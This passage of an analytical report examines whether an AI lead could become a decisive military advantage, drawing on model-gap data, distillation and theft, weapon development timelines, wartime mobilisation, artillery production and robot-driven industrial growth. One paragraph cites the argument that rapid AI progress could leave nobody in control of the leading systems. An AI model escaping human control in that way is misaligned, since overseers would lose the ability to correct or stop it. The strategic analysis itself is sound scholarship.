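These arguments do not show how long AI leads last in practice. Epoch AI, a research institute that measures AI progress, combines results from many tests into a single score called the Epoch Capabilities Index. It regularly compares "open-weight" models, which anyone can download and run, with "closed" ones, which their developers keep on their own computers. The figures below come from its *Open-weight models*, except for the last row, which comes from its comparison of American and Chinese models.

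| Follower and leader | Ability | Published or covering | Average lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open and closed models | General | October 2025 | 3 months |
| Open and closed models | General | January–May 2026 | 4 months |
| Open and closed models | Visual reasoning (furniture assembly) | September 2026 | about 7 months |
| Open and closed models | Cyber | October 2026 | 6–7 months |
| Chinese and American models | General | since 2023 | 7 months (range 4–14) |

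The two kinds of comparison overlap, because many of the best open-weight models are Chinese. Government testers have found similar gaps. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model released in June 2026, and put it 4 to 7 months behind the best closed models at cyber tasks, compared with 6 to 10 months for earlier models. CAISI, the American government's testing centre, judged that GLM-5.2 probably had the strongest cyber capabilities of any open-weight model at its release, but was well behind the strongest closed American models.

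Other measures make the gap look much smaller. Business Today (2026) reports that Stanford University's AI Index described the gap between American and Chinese models as "effectively closed", with the top American model only 2.7% ahead in March 2026. Such percentages can be misleading. The 8-point gap that Epoch AI found between open and closed models is only about 5% of a leading model's score, but it is about the same as the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart.

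Lags in months can also mislead. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) points out that they show how old a model the follower has matched, not how far it is from the best model available. GLM-5.2 matched a closed model from 3.4 months earlier, but it scored 51 on another index when the best closed model already scored 60. The lead, measured as the time the follower would need to reach the best model's current score, can therefore be longer than the lag. According to Epoch AI, the best score on its own index has been rising by 14 points a year. At that pace, a follower would need about seven months to gain 8 points.

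Leads of four to seven months support Kokotajlo's premise that leads of 0.3 to 3 years are common, but only at the low end of that range. They are weaker evidence on whether a leader could keep such a lead. If progress became ten times faster and the leader's stock of secret ideas stayed the same, a seven-month lead would shrink to three weeks.

The followers also keep improving. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that Kimi K3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot announced in July 2026, ranked third on an independent index soon after its release, behind two American models. But all these comparisons cover only models that outsiders can test, so a company that kept its best system for its own research could be further ahead than they show.

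### Copying, distillation and theft

Followers can catch up without repeating all the research. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) describes how several companies produced reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first one, some with several times less computing power for training. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. Researchers also change jobs and take what they know with them, as Slater did.

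Another method is to train a model on a better model's answers, which the industry loosely calls distillation. Anthropic has accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of doing this with its Claude models. Epoch AI thinks distillation can give a follower broadly similar abilities with several times less computing power, but calls the evidence patchy. Distillation also works less well as the copy gets smaller. DeepSeek's R1 model scored 71.5% on a test of graduate-level science questions, while the copies DeepSeek distilled from it scored 62.1% with 32 billion parameters and 49.1% with 7 billion.

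Distillation has other limits. A follower can learn only from models it can use, so a leader could stop it by withholding its best systems, but the leader would lose revenue, and Christiano's objection would apply again. Distilled models may also do well on standard tests and worse elsewhere. To get strong reasoning across many tasks, a follower still needs large-scale training by trial and error.

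Theft would avoid most of these limits, because the thief would get the trained model itself. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, argue that AI companies can't currently stop a capable state from stealing their models. On the five-level security scale they use, only the highest level protects against top-priority operations by the best-resourced states. AI companies are generally thought to be at level 2 or 3, and reaching level 4 or 5 would take much more than a few months of quick fixes.

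A stolen model, however, soon falls behind if the leader is improving its systems quickly. The thief must then either steal again or have the skill and equipment to improve the stolen one. Spies gave Soviet scientists a description of the American bomb, but the Soviet Union still had to find uranium and build reactors. Similarly, whoever steals an AI model still needs computing power to develop it.

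### Having a model and being able to run it

Two countries with the same model may be able to do very different amounts of work with it. If one has ten times as many chips, it can run ten million copies as researchers, engineers or analysts while the other runs one million, and neither espionage nor distillation changes that ratio. Or it can run as many copies as its rival and use the other nine-tenths of its chips for experiments and training. Capacity already seems to be scarce, since Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that demand for the output of AI models is growing much faster than supply.

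A tenfold gap in computing spending is realistic. In 2025, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing as two leading Chinese companies, MiniMax and Zhipu AI (the maker of GLM), combined. Epoch AI doubts that clever algorithms, copying and distillation can fully make up for a disadvantage of that size. Companies with more compute can copy too, and they can run more of the experiments that lead to new methods.

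The gap is partly the result of policy. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, although it has changed the rules several times. The Netherlands has not let ASML sell its most advanced chipmaking machines to China, which makes it harder for the country to produce such chips itself. Chinese companies have responded by smuggling chips and renting computing power abroad.

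So far the export controls have not left Chinese models very far behind. According to Epoch AI, this is because the overall compute gap has probably stayed about the same. American companies are now building enormous data centres, which could widen it. Epoch AI thinks the gap is unlikely to narrow much in the next two or three years, because of the controls and because China would find it hard to expand its own chip production quickly. After that, the gap depends on smuggling, export policy and how quickly China learns to make its own chips. If AI systems do much of the research on better AI, even a constant compute gap could produce a growing gap in capability, because the side with more chips could run more AI researchers. The RAND model allows for this through its hardware gap.

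Export controls therefore protect a lead differently from the secrecy in Kokotajlo's argument. A secret can leak in an afternoon, but a country without chip factories needs years to build them. Controls also depend less on a laboratory's security. But they give the follower a strong reason to build its own chip industry, which the leader can't take away once it exists.

### A rival that is only slightly behind

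Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that people who want to race to AGI often compare future AI with an opponent using today's AI, although rivals will also have advanced by then. Such people seem to imagine a level of capability that beats any opponent with weaker AI, but a system that could overwhelm a country using today's AI might not overwhelm one whose systems were nearly as good. If we number successive levels of capability, a country at level 30 might dominate a rival at level 15 without being able to dominate one at level 29.

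The abilities of slightly older models give this argument some support. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3, the open-weight model that was 6 to 7 months behind on cyber tasks, could turn published but unreleased security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks for about $1,000 each. A rival with such a model would be far from helpless. The argument is weaker where small differences decide the outcome, because a follower whose defences miss one new method of attack may suffer as much as if it had been years behind.

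During an intelligence explosion, in which each AI system rapidly develops a better one, a lead of fifteen levels might amount to only months. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that such rapid progress could produce a large gap, but they argue that it would also make it more likely that nobody stayed in control of the leading systems, in which case no state would have a DSA. They also think that rivals would try to steal the technology or sabotage the project before the gap became too large.

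Kokotajlo and Davidson have disagreed about how quickly a follower could copy new technology in these conditions. Kokotajlo argued that engineers who take apart a rival's new product work at human speed, so the product would be obsolete before they finished. Davidson replied that the follower would have advanced AI too, so copying should speed up along with inventing. Much then depends on how good the follower's AI is. In *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by Kokotajlo and colleagues, the AI of a project six months behind would not yet match the best human researchers when the leader's AI had made its research a hundred times faster. Davidson agreed that copying could plausibly be too slow in that case.

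Davidson and Kokotajlo still disagree about whether followers could catch up. Davidson thinks the rapid improvement in software might run out, letting followers obtain AI about as good as the leader's. If building the new factories and robots took many years, those followers would have time to catch up. Kokotajlo expects the software improvement and the industrial expansion to overlap, so that a leader with a six-month head start would control more than half of the world's useful productive capacity before its rivals had comparable AI.

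## How quickly could AI turn a research lead into new weapons?

A lead of six months in AI is short compared with the time it usually takes to develop a weapon. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for the US Congress, reviews the Pentagon's most expensive weapons every year. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) puts the average time from the start of a major programme to its first usable product at just over 12 years. (The headline of Military Times' *Pentagon's top new weapons programs are 12 years behind schedule* (2026) calls this a delay, but it is the whole expected duration.)

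GAO measures from the formal start of a programme, which often comes after years of basic research, to "initial operational capability", when some units have the weapon and can operate and maintain it. The 43 programmes that have reached this point took 11 years on average. Another 17 are still in development and are expected to take over 12 years. Six more are so far behind schedule that they have no current date for reaching this point, and GAO leaves them out of the average.

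### From idea to use

The table lists the stages a weapon goes through, though they overlap in practice. Doctrine means an armed force's settled view of how to fight.

| Stage | What AI could speed up | What sets a floor |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Theory, simulation, searches for materials and algorithms | Slow experiments, making new materials |
| Design | Drawings, software, comparing thousands of variants | Deciding what the weapon is for |
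| Prototype | Planning the work, finding faults | Custom parts, scarce materials, skilled workers |
| Testing | Choosing tests, analysing results, replacing some with simulations | Flight hours, test ranges, rare failures, certification |
| Start of production | Factory layout, quality control | Machine tools, new plants, suppliers' delays |
| Training | Simulators, individual instruction | How fast people learn, exercises with real equipment |
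| Doctrine | War games, analysis of exercises | Agreement among commanders, experience |

Research is the stage with the most room to speed up. In *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025), all affiliated with the American nuclear weapons laboratory Los Alamos, collect examples from other groups' published research. One AI weather model ran 45,000 times faster than conventional simulations, which resemble those used in weapons design. They estimate that faster computers alone would not have produced such a gain until 2045. Another AI system identified nearly 400,000 new stable compounds. Finding that many would have taken more than a century at the earlier rate of about 2,500 a year.

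AI also makes it cheap to try ideas that will probably fail. Generous and colleagues suppose a team of mathematicians might spend a million dollars on one promising idea for breaking a code. They think AI systems could generate and test a thousand ideas in minutes for a few hundred dollars. Testing many ideas this way works best when a computer can check the answers, as in code-breaking.

AI helps less with developing physical things. Most of the 400,000 compounds exist only as predictions, so someone still has to make them and test whether they survive heat, salt water and years of storage. AI simulations also depend on past data. The weather model learned from decades of observations, which don't exist for a new kind of weapon.

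Nuclear weapons show how far simulation can replace testing. The United States has not exploded one since 1992 and relies heavily on computer models to check that its warheads still work. But the models draw on data from more than 1,000 earlier tests, and the warheads are close to tested designs. An AI-designed weapon that worked on a new principle would have no comparable tests to draw on.

Skipping tests can be worse than waiting for them. The US Navy entered the Second World War having hardly ever fired its Mark 14 torpedo with a live warhead. The torpedo ran too deep, often exploded too early, and often failed to explode when it hit a ship squarely. Each fault hid the next, so the Navy took nearly two years of war to fix them all.

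### Fast programmes and slow ones

Some very advanced weapons have arrived much sooner than GAO's average would suggest.

| Weapon | Start | First use or operational unit | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb | August 1942 | August 1945 | 3 |
| Polaris missile submarine | December 1956 | November 1960 | 4 |
| F-35 fighter | October 2001 | July 2015 | 14 |

The difference is large, even though all three start dates leave out earlier research. Physicists discovered nuclear fission in 1938, and the companies competing to build the F-35 had already flown prototypes.

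How quickly a country can turn research into weapons depends on more than money. The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion, or a little over $30 billion at today's prices, which is much less than the United States has spent on the F-35. But the project had priority for scarce people and materials, and it could pay for several approaches at once. It tried three ways of enriching uranium while also building reactors to make plutonium. The Army set up a special bomber group seven months before the first test explosion, so the crews were ready by the time the bombs were built.

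The atomic bomb also had to meet less demanding requirements than the F-35. It only had to work once, while the F-35 has to fly safely for thousands of hours, in three versions, for three American services and many foreign ones. The Cipher Brief's *Can the Pentagon Buy Faster Before the Next War Arrives?* cites GAO's finding that the F-35's original development programme ended only in March 2024, over a decade late.

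Polaris, the first American ballistic missile built for submarines, was ready quickly partly because the Navy used what it already had and accepted a shorter range than planned. It made its first missile submarine by adding a missile section to an attack submarine already under construction. But the speed also led to faulty warheads. Engineers had fitted the warhead with a new safety device during a pause in nuclear testing, and the Navy later discovered that many of the early warheads would probably not have exploded.

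Technical complexity explains some of the slowness of recent programmes, but evidence suggests that avoidable choices explain a good deal of it too. The F-15EX, a new version of a 1970s fighter, entered a fast-track scheme with proven technology and reached full-rate production within five years. By contrast, GAO found that 18 of the 40 programmes that entered the scheme between 2018 and 2025 did so with immature technology. The Army has tried three times in eight years to give soldiers augmented-reality headsets and has not delivered an operational one, according to a separate GAO report.

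These cases suggest that a determined government could often halve today's development times without AI, at least when the technology is ready. A stronger claim would be rash, because people tend to remember the crash programmes that succeeded. In one that failed, the United States spent about fifteen years and a billion dollars on a nuclear-powered bomber but never flew one under nuclear power.

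The atomic bomb also shows the limits of faster design. More than 80% of the Manhattan Project's money went on producing uranium and plutonium, compared with about 4% on the laboratory that designed the bombs. The uranium bomb was ready, except for its uranium, about three months before the attack on Hiroshima. An AI that sped up the design work would not have made the bomb available any sooner, though an AI that found a better way to enrich uranium might have.

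### A bottleneck calculation

Suppose a programme takes *T*₀ years, that a share *p* of this time goes on work AI can speed up, and that AI makes this work *s* times as fast. If the stages follow one another, the new duration is

$$T = T_0\left(1 - p + \frac{p}{s}\right).$$

Suppose research and design take six years of a ten-year programme. If AI makes them ten times faster, they take 0.6 years, but the other four years of work remain, so the programme takes 4.6 years. Even if research and design took no time, the programme would take four years.

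To see what happens if testing also speeds up, suppose the other four years consist of two years of testing, one of preparing for production, and one of training and working out doctrine.

| What changes | Total years |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 |
| Research and design 10 times faster | 4.6 |
| Same, and testing twice as fast | 3.6 |
| Same, but testing 10 times faster | 2.8 |
| Same, with production set-up and training at the same time | 1.8 |

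Once research and design take only 0.6 years, making them another ten times faster saves about half a year, while doubling the speed of testing saves a full year. A leader would therefore gain more by using its AI systems for testing and production, and by building more test ranges, than by adding researchers. There is already some room for improvement here, since GAO reports that few programmes have a "digital twin" (a computer model kept up to date with data from the real weapon) that meets its standards.

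The calculation treats testing as one stage, but engineers usually test a weapon, find a fault, change the design and test again. A weapon that needs four rounds, each with six months of redesign and six months of testing, would take four years. If AI made redesign ten times faster, the four rounds would take about 26 months. If AI also improved the designs enough that only two rounds were needed, they would take about 13 months, and total testing time would halve even though each round of testing still took six months.

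The result depends on the assumed 60% share. With a share of 30%, the same tenfold speed-up would leave a ten-year programme taking 7.3 years.

A six-month lead in AI can matter even if a weapon takes 4.6 years, because the follower faces the same delay. If both sides need 4.6 years and the follower starts six months later, the leader will have the weapon to itself for six months. But the long wait gives the follower time to steal the design, prepare a defence or use force. The leader must also build enough of the weapon and win with it during those six months.

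A long wait also makes a weapon outdated before it arrives. If research moves ten times faster, a design that spends four years in testing and production will miss what would once have been forty years of research. Generous and colleagues compare weapons programmes and science to two clocks that used to run together. The first Columbia-class missile submarine has been under construction since 2020 and is due in 2031, and the US Navy plans to use the class until late in the century. Even modest changes to a nuclear warhead usually take about a decade. Generous and colleagues doubt that modifications could keep such systems ahead of AI-driven threats. They suggest preparing a wide variety of other weapons instead, though they admit that this could start an arms race.

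A leader can reduce the problem by designing weapons that can be changed later, especially through software. But every change to a safety-critical system needs new tests, so a shorter minimum delay remains.

### The case for speed

MacAskill and Moorhouse think AI researchers would probably fit a century of progress into a decade. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, they illustrate this pace by imagining the last hundred years sped up tenfold. The Manhattan Project would then have started only about three months before the bombing of Hiroshima.

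They think progress would be fastest in fields that depend on reasoning or simulation, such as mathematics and computer science, and slower where experiments are slow or expensive. People and institutions would also lag. For example, after the results of the main trial of Pfizer's COVID vaccine came out, the American drug regulator took almost a month to hold the meeting that led to the vaccine's approval. One possible reason was a rule requiring 15 days' notice.

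A government that felt threatened could quickly abolish a rule like that. Much of today's 12-year average may consist of similar delays, which would make it a poor guide to what a frightened or ambitious state could do. But a government could not abolish the time a reactor needs to make plutonium or the time metal takes to crack from fatigue, though engineers can sometimes shorten fatigue tests by using harsher conditions.

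Cyber weapons come closest to avoiding the minimum time needed to build and test a weapon, because they need no factory and their makers can test them on copies of the target's software. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy Secretary, says in ChinaTalk's *Richard Danzig on AI and Cyber* that the first country to automate attack and defence will have an advantage that is "significant but perishable". That country could repair its own systems before others attacked them, and plant hidden tools in an opponent's systems. The advantage will fade as opponents develop similar tools and repair the same weaknesses.

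Even cyberattacks can take time to prepare, because attackers need access to the target and must know how its owners have set it up. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged uranium centrifuges in Iran around 2010, had to affect physical machines in a particular way, and press reports said its makers had tested it on real centrifuges of the same type. Government software purchases can also be slow. The US Air Force spent over 13 years and more than $7 billion on a new control system for GPS satellites before its head of acquisition recommended cancelling it.

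Cheap, disposable weapons also take less time to develop, because there is less need for years of reliability tests. If one small drone in ten fails, its owner can launch more. Both sides in Ukraine have changed their drones' software and radio equipment within weeks as the other side learned to jam them. AI could make these changes much faster, as long as the new design uses parts that factories already make.

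How fast AI could produce a military advantage therefore depends heavily on the weapons required. A leader that could win with malware and drones might need only months, while one that needed a new kind of submarine or a reliable defence against nuclear missiles would probably need years, even with excellent AI.

### Why complex weapons resist newcomers

Political scientists Andrea and Mauro Gilli give a reason to expect slow progress on the most complex weapons. In *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (2019), they argue that weapons have become so much more complex that copying them no longer saves much time or money. They therefore reject the common view that technologically less advanced countries enjoy an "advantage of backwardness" because they can copy what others have paid to invent. Britain's battleship *Dreadnought* entered service in 1906, and Germany had a comparable ship less than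 three years later. China, they argue, has struggled far longer to match American fighter aircraft, despite globalisation and cyber espionage.

One reason is that small faults can ruin a complex weapon. The Gillis point out in The Diplomat's *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (2019) that even a 0.1% chance of engine failure is unacceptable in a single-engine fighter. Another is that much of the necessary knowledge is tacit, meaning people learn it by doing and can't fully write it down. In War on the Rocks, they quote former US Defense Secretary Ashton Carter and his co-authors: "what cannot be written down can hardly be stolen."

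A reply, The Diplomat's *From the Dreadnought to Modern Stealth* (2019), objects that export controls, patents and treaties also slow imitation, and that nobody would need them if complexity were enough of a barrier. It adds that the Gillis say little about the arms trade, through which a country can buy what it can't copy. Their example is also weaker now that China flies hundreds of J-20 stealth fighters, many with Chinese engines. But the J-20 entered service in 2017, more than eleven years after the American F-22, still a long delay for a country with China's resources.

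If the Gillis are right, a country that led in AI but had never built a good jet engine could not quickly become a first-rate air power. But if an AI leader did build a much better weapon, it could expect rivals to take longer to match the weapon than to match its AI models.

AI might make tacit knowledge easier to steal. This knowledge is hard to steal now because it exists in the habits of thousands of engineers and workers. If AI systems learned the same skills by designing and testing weapons, much of the knowledge would be in the trained model, a file that a thief could copy. Skills such as welding submarine hulls would remain harder to steal until robots did that work too.

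### Why armies change slowly

A weapon is of little use to an army that doesn't know how to fight with it. In 1940 France had about as many tanks as Germany, and some French tanks had thicker armour and better guns. But the French army spread many of its tanks among its infantry, and few had good radios. German divisions combined tanks, radios and air support, and France fell in six weeks.

*The Diffusion of Military Power* (Horowitz, 2010) argues that military innovations spread to states that have both the money to buy or build the technology and the ability to change how they recruit, train and operate. Expensive innovations that fit existing practices favour rich, established powers. Newcomers can have the advantage when an innovation requires major reorganisation, because successful organisations resist giving up the practices that made them successful.

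In *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018), Horowitz compares AI with electricity or the combustion engine rather than with a particular weapon. He thinks military uses of AI could spread quickly because private companies drive much of the research and sell to many customers. Being first would then bring little advantage, and the countries that reorganised best to use them would gain the most.

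*Engines of Power* (Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe, 2021) develops the comparison with electricity. It argues that general-purpose technologies, which affect almost every part of an economy, have broad but delayed effects on armed forces, and that countries with a strong civilian industry in the technology benefit most. The US Navy had electric light on a warship by 1883, but ships did not have radio until around 1900 or useful radar until the late 1930s. Radio and radar both depended on further inventions, trained electricians and an industry able to supply the parts.

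AI may not take as long. Advanced AI could do much of the work of installing itself, whereas dynamos could not train electricians or redesign ships. Autonomous weapons could also avoid part of the training delay, because a software update would give every drone the same new skill at once. Commanders would still need to trust the machines and agree on how to use them. They might do so quickly if they were losing a war, but a country trying to exploit a short peacetime advantage would not be under that pressure.

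### Conversion as a task for institutions

In 2026 several writers treated turning AI research into power as something governments have to organise. Lohn's report for CSET describes eight types of competitive advantage that AI might provide, with examples from chess, athletics, finance and cybersecurity. He finds that in each, better AI can be decisive, substantial, negligible or even harmful, depending on how it is used.

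Lohn then sorts the ways an advantage could lead to victory into six categories of "theories of victory". One is dominance, in which the stronger side enforces its will. He considers this the main American approach to AI so far. Another is denial, or preventing opponents from achieving their goals, as export controls are meant to do. A third is cooperation, in which countries spread the work and share the gains.

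The choice between denial and dominance affects how much a government has to convert, and how soon. For example, a country that only wanted to stop an invasion fleet might need a few dozen AI-designed submarine-detecting sensors in one strait, while a country pursuing dominance would need them across whole oceans, along with ships or aircraft able to attack what they found. Denial is therefore possible sooner, which helps a follower that only wants to keep its independence.

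*How AI Innovation Becomes Geopolitical Power* (Foreign Affairs, 2026) gives a more hopeful view of what the leader can do. It notes that most of the advances that matter for security are now in cybersecurity, where two companies used AI to find weaknesses in PHP, software that supports an estimated 70% of websites. It predicts similar advances in biology, code-breaking, electronic warfare and materials. Private firms and universities will make most of these advances with commercial models, so they will soon reach America's rivals too.

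The essay describes the short period before this happens as the US government's opportunity. To use it, the government would need what the essay calls a "conversion machine", meaning institutions that can anticipate breakthroughs, judge their importance, and develop and deploy new capabilities before rivals do. This seems sound for software. But for a weapon that takes 4.6 years, a period of a few months would end long before the first unit was ready, and the leader would gain only a head start on the remaining stages.

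The US government has promised to move faster. In January 2026 the Pentagon adopted a strategy declaring that the risks of moving too slowly now outweighed those of imperfection, but The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model* says that funding did not follow. The armed services are also rewriting their rules for choosing and managing weapons programmes. GAO's *Weapon Systems Acquisition*, published in December 2026, found that their plans did not fully provide for developing weapons in small, repeated steps or let programme managers make the necessary trade-offs.

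Differences between institutions could easily outweigh a small lead in AI. Suppose the leader takes 4.6 years to field a weapon, and a follower gets equally good AI six months later. If the follower tests twice as fast, it needs only 3.6 years and fields the weapon six months before the leader.

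## How fast could a richer economy build a larger force?

A country gains little from fielding a new weapon first if it can make only a few dozen. A large force requires mass production, and a country's total output doesn't show how soon that could start. Most of a rich country's output is services, such as health care and retail, which can't be switched directly to making weapons. To make more weapons, the country has to move people into factories, build or convert those factories, and supply them with machine tools, electricity, metals and explosives. More spending helps, but at first it may mostly raise prices, because every manufacturer is bidding for the same machines and skilled workers.

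### American mobilisation in the Second World War

The United States carried out the most famous conversion of this kind. The shares of income in the table are Harrison's.

| Year | Military aircraft built | Share of national income spent on war |
|---|---|---|
| 1939 | about 2,100 | 1% |
| 1940 | about 6,000 | 2% |
| 1941 | about 19,400 | 11% |
| 1942 | about 47,800 | 32% |
| 1943 | about 85,900 | over 40% |
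| 1944 | about 96,300 | over 40% |

Aircraft production rose 46-fold in five years, which is a doubling every 11 months. The whole economy didn't double in that time. The aircraft industry could grow so much faster because it started small and could take workers, metal and factories from the rest of the economy. By 1944 it had little left to take, and production rose by only 12%.

Construction of Liberty ships, the standard cargo ships of the war, sped up similarly. The first took 244 days from the start of construction to delivery in December 1941. By 1943 the average was about 40 days. One yard launched a ship in under five days, but that was a publicity stunt using parts prepared in advance. The economist Peter Thompson found in 2001 that earlier studies had overstated how much the shipbuilders gained from learning on the job. Much of the gain came from investment in the yards and from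 lower quality, and some hulls cracked.

This effort began well before Pearl Harbor, so it took longer than the two years one gets by counting from the attack. French and British orders paid for new aircraft engine capacity from 1939. President Roosevelt called for 50,000 aircraft a year in May 1940, and within months the government was financing factories and drafting soldiers. Machine tool makers raised their sales from about $200 million in 1939 to about $1.3 billion in 1942, and weapons production did not approach its peak until then. Even Ford, the world's best-known mass producer, took until 1944 to reach its target of about one bomber an hour at Willow Run, a plant it had started building in spring 1941.

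The United States also had a lot of spare capacity. About 15% of its workers were unemployed in 1940, and its carmakers could switch from cars to tanks and engines. About a quarter of American workers were in manufacturing then, compared with about 8% today. A modern service economy would have fewer factories to convert and fewer people who knew how to run them.

### Shells since 2022

The war in Ukraine is a more recent test. The combined GDP of NATO countries is more than 20 times Russia's at market exchange rates, or roughly nine times after adjusting for price differences. Yet for most of the war Russia has made more artillery ammunition than all of them combined.

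Dagens' *Russia not seeking peace* reports that Estonia's foreign intelligence service estimates Russia made 3.5 million rounds in 2023, 4.5 million in 2024 and about 7 million in 2025, 17 times as many as in 2021. These totals include mortar rounds, rockets and tank ammunition. Howitzer shells, the fairest comparison with NATO's figures, made up 3.4 million of the 2025 total.

At the start of the full-scale war, the European Union could make only 300,000 to 400,000 shells a year, according to *NATO to Increase Artillery Shell Production to 4 Million a Year* (Abramovych, 2026). The United States made fewer than 200,000. *NATO Plans to Produce 4 Million Shells a Year* (Burkov, 2026) reports that NATO's secretary general, Mark Rutte, expects the alliance to reach 4 million by 2027 and that members have already committed $37 billion to expanding their arms industries. If NATO reaches 4 million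 and Russia's output stays at its 2025 level, NATO will be making less than 20% more howitzer shells than Russia five years after the war began.

It is harder to say how NATO's ammunition production compares with Russia's now. In mid-2025 Rutte said that Russia made as much ammunition in three months as NATO made in a year, but that November he said NATO had overtaken Russia. Production can't have changed that much in a few months, so he was probably counting different things.

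Russia was faster partly because it had prepared for this kind of war. Focus.ua's *Shell Production in Russia Has Grown 17-fold*, citing the same Estonian report, says that Russia went to war with about 20 million rounds in storage and increased production in 2022 and 2023 by restarting idle lines. It relied on heavy spending and larger plants only later. Western armies had expected to fight short wars with air power, so they had kept few lines open, and their suppliers were reluctant to build new ones without long contracts. Russia also gets more shells for its money, because an older 152 mm shell costs it about €1,050 and a comparable Western one costs several times as much.

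Russia imported another 5 to 7 million rounds from Iran and North Korea between 2023 and 2025. *Russia has significantly increased production of shells* reports that North Korea, one of the poorest countries in the world, supplied up to half of the shells Russia fired in late 2025. North Korea had kept large stocks of shells and the factories to replace them, which a country's income doesn't measure.

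Russia's production has weak points too. Its explosives depend on concentrated nitric acid from plants in just two cities. Cazalet (2026), in *Russia’s munitions race will be decided by the slowest layer*, argues that the slowest part of the industrial system will determine how much Russia can make. Building more shell factories wouldn't help if there were no acid.

The worst of Ukraine's shell shortage seems to be over. Axe (2026), in *Ukraine Solved Its Artillery Problem*, says Ukraine needs about a million shells a year, makes half of them and gets the rest from allies. It also needs fewer shells than it once did because drones now do much of the work of artillery.

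NATO countries have not been fighting this war themselves, and most of them spend a much smaller share of income on their forces than Russia does, so their slow start is weak evidence about what they could do if fully mobilised. It is much better evidence that countries with an enormous economic lead may still have no lead in a particular weapon for several years if nobody has prepared the factories.

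### Robots that build robots

In all these cases, governments had to make more weapons with a limited supply of workers. *The Industrial Explosion* (Davidson and Hadshar, 2025) describes how AI could remove this limit.

At first, AI would direct human workers. It could watch them through phone cameras, advise them in real time and reorganise whole factories. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that this could raise physical output about tenfold. Individual workers would produce twice as much, better-run organisations would triple output, and office workers taking manual jobs after AI replaced them would double it again. The estimate is probably too generous, because a factory whose machines are all in use gains little from extra workers.

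Robots would then take over the physical work, until factories could together make every part needed for more robots and factories. Davidson and Hadshar think this loop could initially double the number of robots in about a year, and they estimate this doubling time in two ways.

One way to estimate the speed is to ask how quickly existing factories could pay for copies of themselves. American manufacturing added $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 using $5.4 trillion of buildings and equipment, so it would take about two years to add as much value as those assets are worth. They think better management by AI could cut this to a year or less. Another way is to ask how quickly a robot could pay for itself. A robot that costs $100,000 and does $240,000 of work a year would take five months. Building new factories in a hurry would raise the cost and lengthen this to between one and two years, while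 not having to pay human engineers would shorten it to about a year. One of their appendices ends with a more cautious "few years", so the estimate is rough even by their own account.

They expect the pace to increase as robots become cheaper to make. Judging by other industries, they think the number of robots would have to double between one and five times before the growth rate doubled. They base an upper limit on animals, suggesting that the number of robots might eventually double in days or weeks because rats can double their numbers in about six weeks and fruit flies in days. These examples show that such speeds are physically possible for animals, but not that anyone could build an industrial economy that grew as fast.

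The calculation from American manufacturing leaves out the mines, power stations and roads that factories depend on. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, includes them using government tables of what each of 402 American industries buys from the others. He finds that a fully automated economy using the production methods of 2017 could double its output in about a year, or in well under two years allowing for construction time. People now consume about four-fifths of what the economy produces, because extra factories would have no one to staff them, but an automated economy could put nearly everything into growth. In *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3*, the estimated doubling time falls to between four and eight months once producers adapt their methods to robots.

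### How long a hundredfold rise would take

If output doubles every *D* years, the time it needs to grow by a factor of *F* is

$$t = D\,\log_2 F.$$

A hundredfold rise takes 6.6 doublings. In the last two rows of the table, growth speeds up. In one, the growth rate doubles after every three doublings, which is within Davidson and Hadshar's range. The other uses Binder's estimate that electricity will take about four years to double and two more to double again, followed by an assumed doubling every year.

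| Pace | Years to a hundredfold rise |
|---|---|
| One doubling every two years | 13.3 |
| One doubling a year | 6.6 |
| One doubling every three months | 1.7 |
| One a year, speeding up | 4.7 |
| Slow start, then one a year | 10.6 |

A military force could grow faster than the economy, as American aircraft production did. If a country raised its military spending from 3% to 30% of output, its economy would need to grow only tenfold, or double 3.3 times, for that spending to increase a hundredfold.

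Robots that are building missiles can't also build more robots, so arming early slows growth. Binder calculates that an economy reinvesting half its output would double every 20 months instead of every year. After five years it would have grown to 8 times its original size, while one that reinvested everything would have grown to 32 times. If the larger economy then switched entirely to weapons, about four months of production could match all the weapons the other had built. A leader confident of being left alone would therefore build factories first and weapons last. But it would be rich and lightly armed for those five years, and catching up would take longer than four months if its factories needed new tools.

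### What could slow it down

The starting stock of robots is small. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) estimates that the world made about 16,000 humanoid robots, 570,000 robotic arms and 16 million drones in 2025. Even if robot makers got the entire supply of precision gears, which connect a robot's motors to its joints, they could make only about 500,000 humanoids a year.

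Denain and Rivière ask what would happen if robots suddenly became very useful at the end of 2027. They think production could plausibly reach 5 to 10 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030. American manufacturing employs about 13 million people, so this would add greatly to the workforce but not replace it instantly. Drone production could reach 100 to 200 million a year, because makers can assemble drones in simple workshops, as Ukrainians did. These estimates assume that ordinary people run the expansion and that robots don't help to build other robots, so they may be too low for the later years.

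New factories also take time to build. Denain and Rivière put the minimum at 6 to 9 months in China and two years or more in most Western countries, although converting an American car plant can take as little as 6 to 10 months. Much of the difference comes from permits and building practice rather than physical limits. Adding power supply often takes longer. American power projects completed in 2023 had typically asked to connect to the grid about five years earlier. A government that thought it was in a race could waive many of these rules, but it would still have to make the transformers and turbines.

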